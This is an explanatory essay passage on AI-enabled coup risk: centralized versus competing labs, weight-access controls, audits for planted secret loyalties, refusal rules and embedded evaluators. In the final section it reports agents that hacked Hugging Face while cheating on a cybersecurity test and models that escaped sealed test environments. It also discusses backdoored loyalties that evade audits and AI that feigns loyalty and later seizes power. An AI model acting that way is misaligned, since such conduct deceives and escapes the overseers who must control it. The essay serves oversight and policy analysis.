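Nobody has the decisive lead that the argument requires, but a lead could grow without outsiders seeing it. METR's findings don't show that Anthropic is pulling away, since its rivals are presumably speeding up too.

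Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He has no record of similar events to calculate this from, so the figure mainly reflects how seriously he takes the danger. A reader who thinks that humans will keep command of armies and that rivals will stay close should put the chance well below 10%.

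### One central project or several companies?

Nationalizing AI companies or combining their work would change who could attempt a coup. The table compares a single government project with several competing companies.

| | One central project | Several competing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the best models | One group, with no customers to win over | Several groups, which sell access to stay in business |
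| Finding a secret loyalty | No outsider understands the latest techniques as well | Rivals have the skill, and their models can monitor one another |
| A hidden flaw or loyalty | Could affect every agency and the armed forces | Affects only those who use that company's models |
| Racing | No domestic rivals, though foreign ones remain | Constant pressure to release first and test less |
| Theft of weights | One site to guard, with government money | Several sites, probably with uneven security |

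Forethought concludes that governments should avoid a single AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Its reasons are good, but with several companies, there are also several people who might try to take power. If there were five companies, and each leader were as likely to attempt a coup as the head of a single project, there would be five times as many attempts on average. Having five companies would then reduce the danger only if each attempt were less than a fifth as likely to succeed. That seems plausible while the companies are close in ability, because the other four could detect the attempt and help the government resist. It is much less plausible if one company has a long lead.

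Competition restrains company heads more than it restrains presidents. A president who wants an obedient model needs only one willing supplier, and the Pentagon found several after Anthropic refused its terms. A government project would give a president such a model without the need to find a supplier, unless Congress and the courts had real power over the project.

Racing mainly increases a different risk, that a company will release or use a model nobody controls. Someone who fears this more than a coup could reasonably prefer a single project. But racing also makes coups easier by encouraging armies to adopt AI before anyone has checked whom it obeys. Companies could slow down together without merging. In July, more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government to make this possible. If a single project goes ahead, Forethought wants several branches of government to oversee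 it and several organisations to sell access to its models. These conditions would preserve some of the benefits of competition, but the president might well resist them.

### Who can reach the weights

A person with a private copy of a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so restricting access to the weights is the most basic safeguard. Forethought recommends requiring several people's permission to use a model without guardrails, logging all use of it, and having different teams control different stages of training. These rules have to apply to the most senior executives because they are the people most likely to attempt a takeover.

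Suppose a chief executive asks for a copy of the company's AI that has no safeguards and keeps no records. If one engineer can provide it, the executive may get it by promising a promotion. If providing it requires three keys held by different people, he has to persuade all three. That protection is still weak if he can fire them all, so at least one should answer to someone else, such as OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust.

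Companies can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from all its weights. If anyone alters the weights, the code changes, so several parties can each keep a copy and use it to detect tampering. However, they can't use it to detect a loyalty that someone planted before training ended.

Protection against spies can conflict with protection against insiders. The easiest way to stop foreign governments from stealing a model is to give very few people access to it, but that leaves those few in sole control. Requiring joint approval for access to the weights partly solves this, because more people can oversee them without any one person being able to copy them. But it also slows down researchers, who retrain models every day, and an executive could use their complaints as an excuse to abolish the requirement.

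### Looking for secret loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that testing small open models from the outside rarely exposed a planted loyalty, even when the testers knew whom it served. Checking the training data worked better. Bigger models may behave differently, but the result supports Forethought's advice that auditors should see a model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it.

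Among the assessors OpenAI has invited in, Apollo Research comes closest to auditing for secret loyalties. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". A model that secretly served OpenAI's chief executive might pass this test, because it would be doing what the person in charge of its developers intended. A proper audit would have to treat the company's leaders as suspects, and they may be reluctant to pay for that.

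### Rules that tell models to refuse

Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, for a reason close to Forethought's first premise. Such a seizure used to need soldiers and officials who could refuse, so Claude should refuse as they might have. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec focuses on particular harms, ruling out the use of the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or weakening people's participation in civic life.

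Publishing these rules lets outsiders object to them and compare them with what the models do. But the rules are hard to apply in the cases that matter most, such as a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts may each claim the law is on their side and a model may not have enough information to judge. Telling models to obey the law isn't enough either, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought gives the example of planting a secret loyalty.

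The rules also restrict customers more than insiders. Some employees of AI companies use versions of the models with few safeguards for research and testing. Forethought proposes that models alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. The idea is attractive, but the models would also have to distinguish people planning a coup from thriller writers and military officers running an exercise.

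Forethought wants companies to limit by contract what officials may do with AI, and to train models to refuse illegal orders. American law may discourage such safeguards when the government is the buyer. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, training a model to refuse can count towards treating its supplier as a national-security risk. The Pentagon demands only lawful uses, so in theory a refusal to help with a coup should not count against the supplier, but the officials giving the order would be the first to decide whether it was lawful.

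### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. For example, a model might corrupt its successor's training. The same argument applies to secret loyalties and exclusive access, which also begin inside the company.

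In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Because the agreement covers practices, METR could in principle report on who uses models without safeguards and for what.

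This improves on the arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR has also been willing to disagree with a company it depends on for access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

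Redactions still seriously limit outside scrutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how fast the company's research was accelerating, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but replied that publishing the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but it would be a poor reason to hide how much computing power a chief executive had reserved for himself.

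OpenAI's programme is narrower. Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.

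Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would matter a great deal in a coup, because the first warning might well come from an engineer. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, which would alert readers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

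Both companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. An evaluator appointed and paid by a regulator would be more independent of the company, but perhaps not of the president.

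### Access for courts and legislatures

A legislature can't restrain a president whose advisers have much better AI than its own. Forethought therefore wants companies to share models that are good at strategy with both the executive and the legislature, including members of every major party. It would keep weapons-design abilities away from most people but have several government bodies supervise their use. People who protect critical systems would get the strongest hacking tools first.

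Suppose a president declares an emergency and his lawyers file 4,000 pages of AI-written argument overnight. Judges with a comparable model could find the weak points by morning, while clerks working alone might need weeks. The judges would need models from more than one company, in case the president's ally had supplied the first. But better analysis doesn't help if a case reaches court too late. The export order against Anthropic's models, for example, ended before any court had ruled on it. For military AI, Forethought suggests requiring several officials to approve any order to a large group of autonomous weapons, and possibly giving a court a veto, which would let judges stop an unlawful order before the weapons acted on it.

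A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many people who would seize power if it were easy won't work for years to make it possible. Some measures are difficult for one person to remove, because they are written into a contract or because other powerful people benefit from them. Staff can also check a leader by refusing to cooperate, as long as the company needs them. Forethought's answer is persuasive about opportunists and is a good reason to adopt the safeguards before anyone has a decisive lead.

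### When the person in charge doesn't control the models

Everything so far assumes that whoever controls an AI company controls its models, but the events of 2026 cast doubt on that. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide. The developers intended neither. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has yet tested that claim. Models this unpredictable would be unreliable in a plot to take power, so for now they may hinder a plotter as well as his opponents. But a plotter might not realise how unreliable they were, and Forethought warns that AI which had only pretended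 to serve him could later take power for itself.
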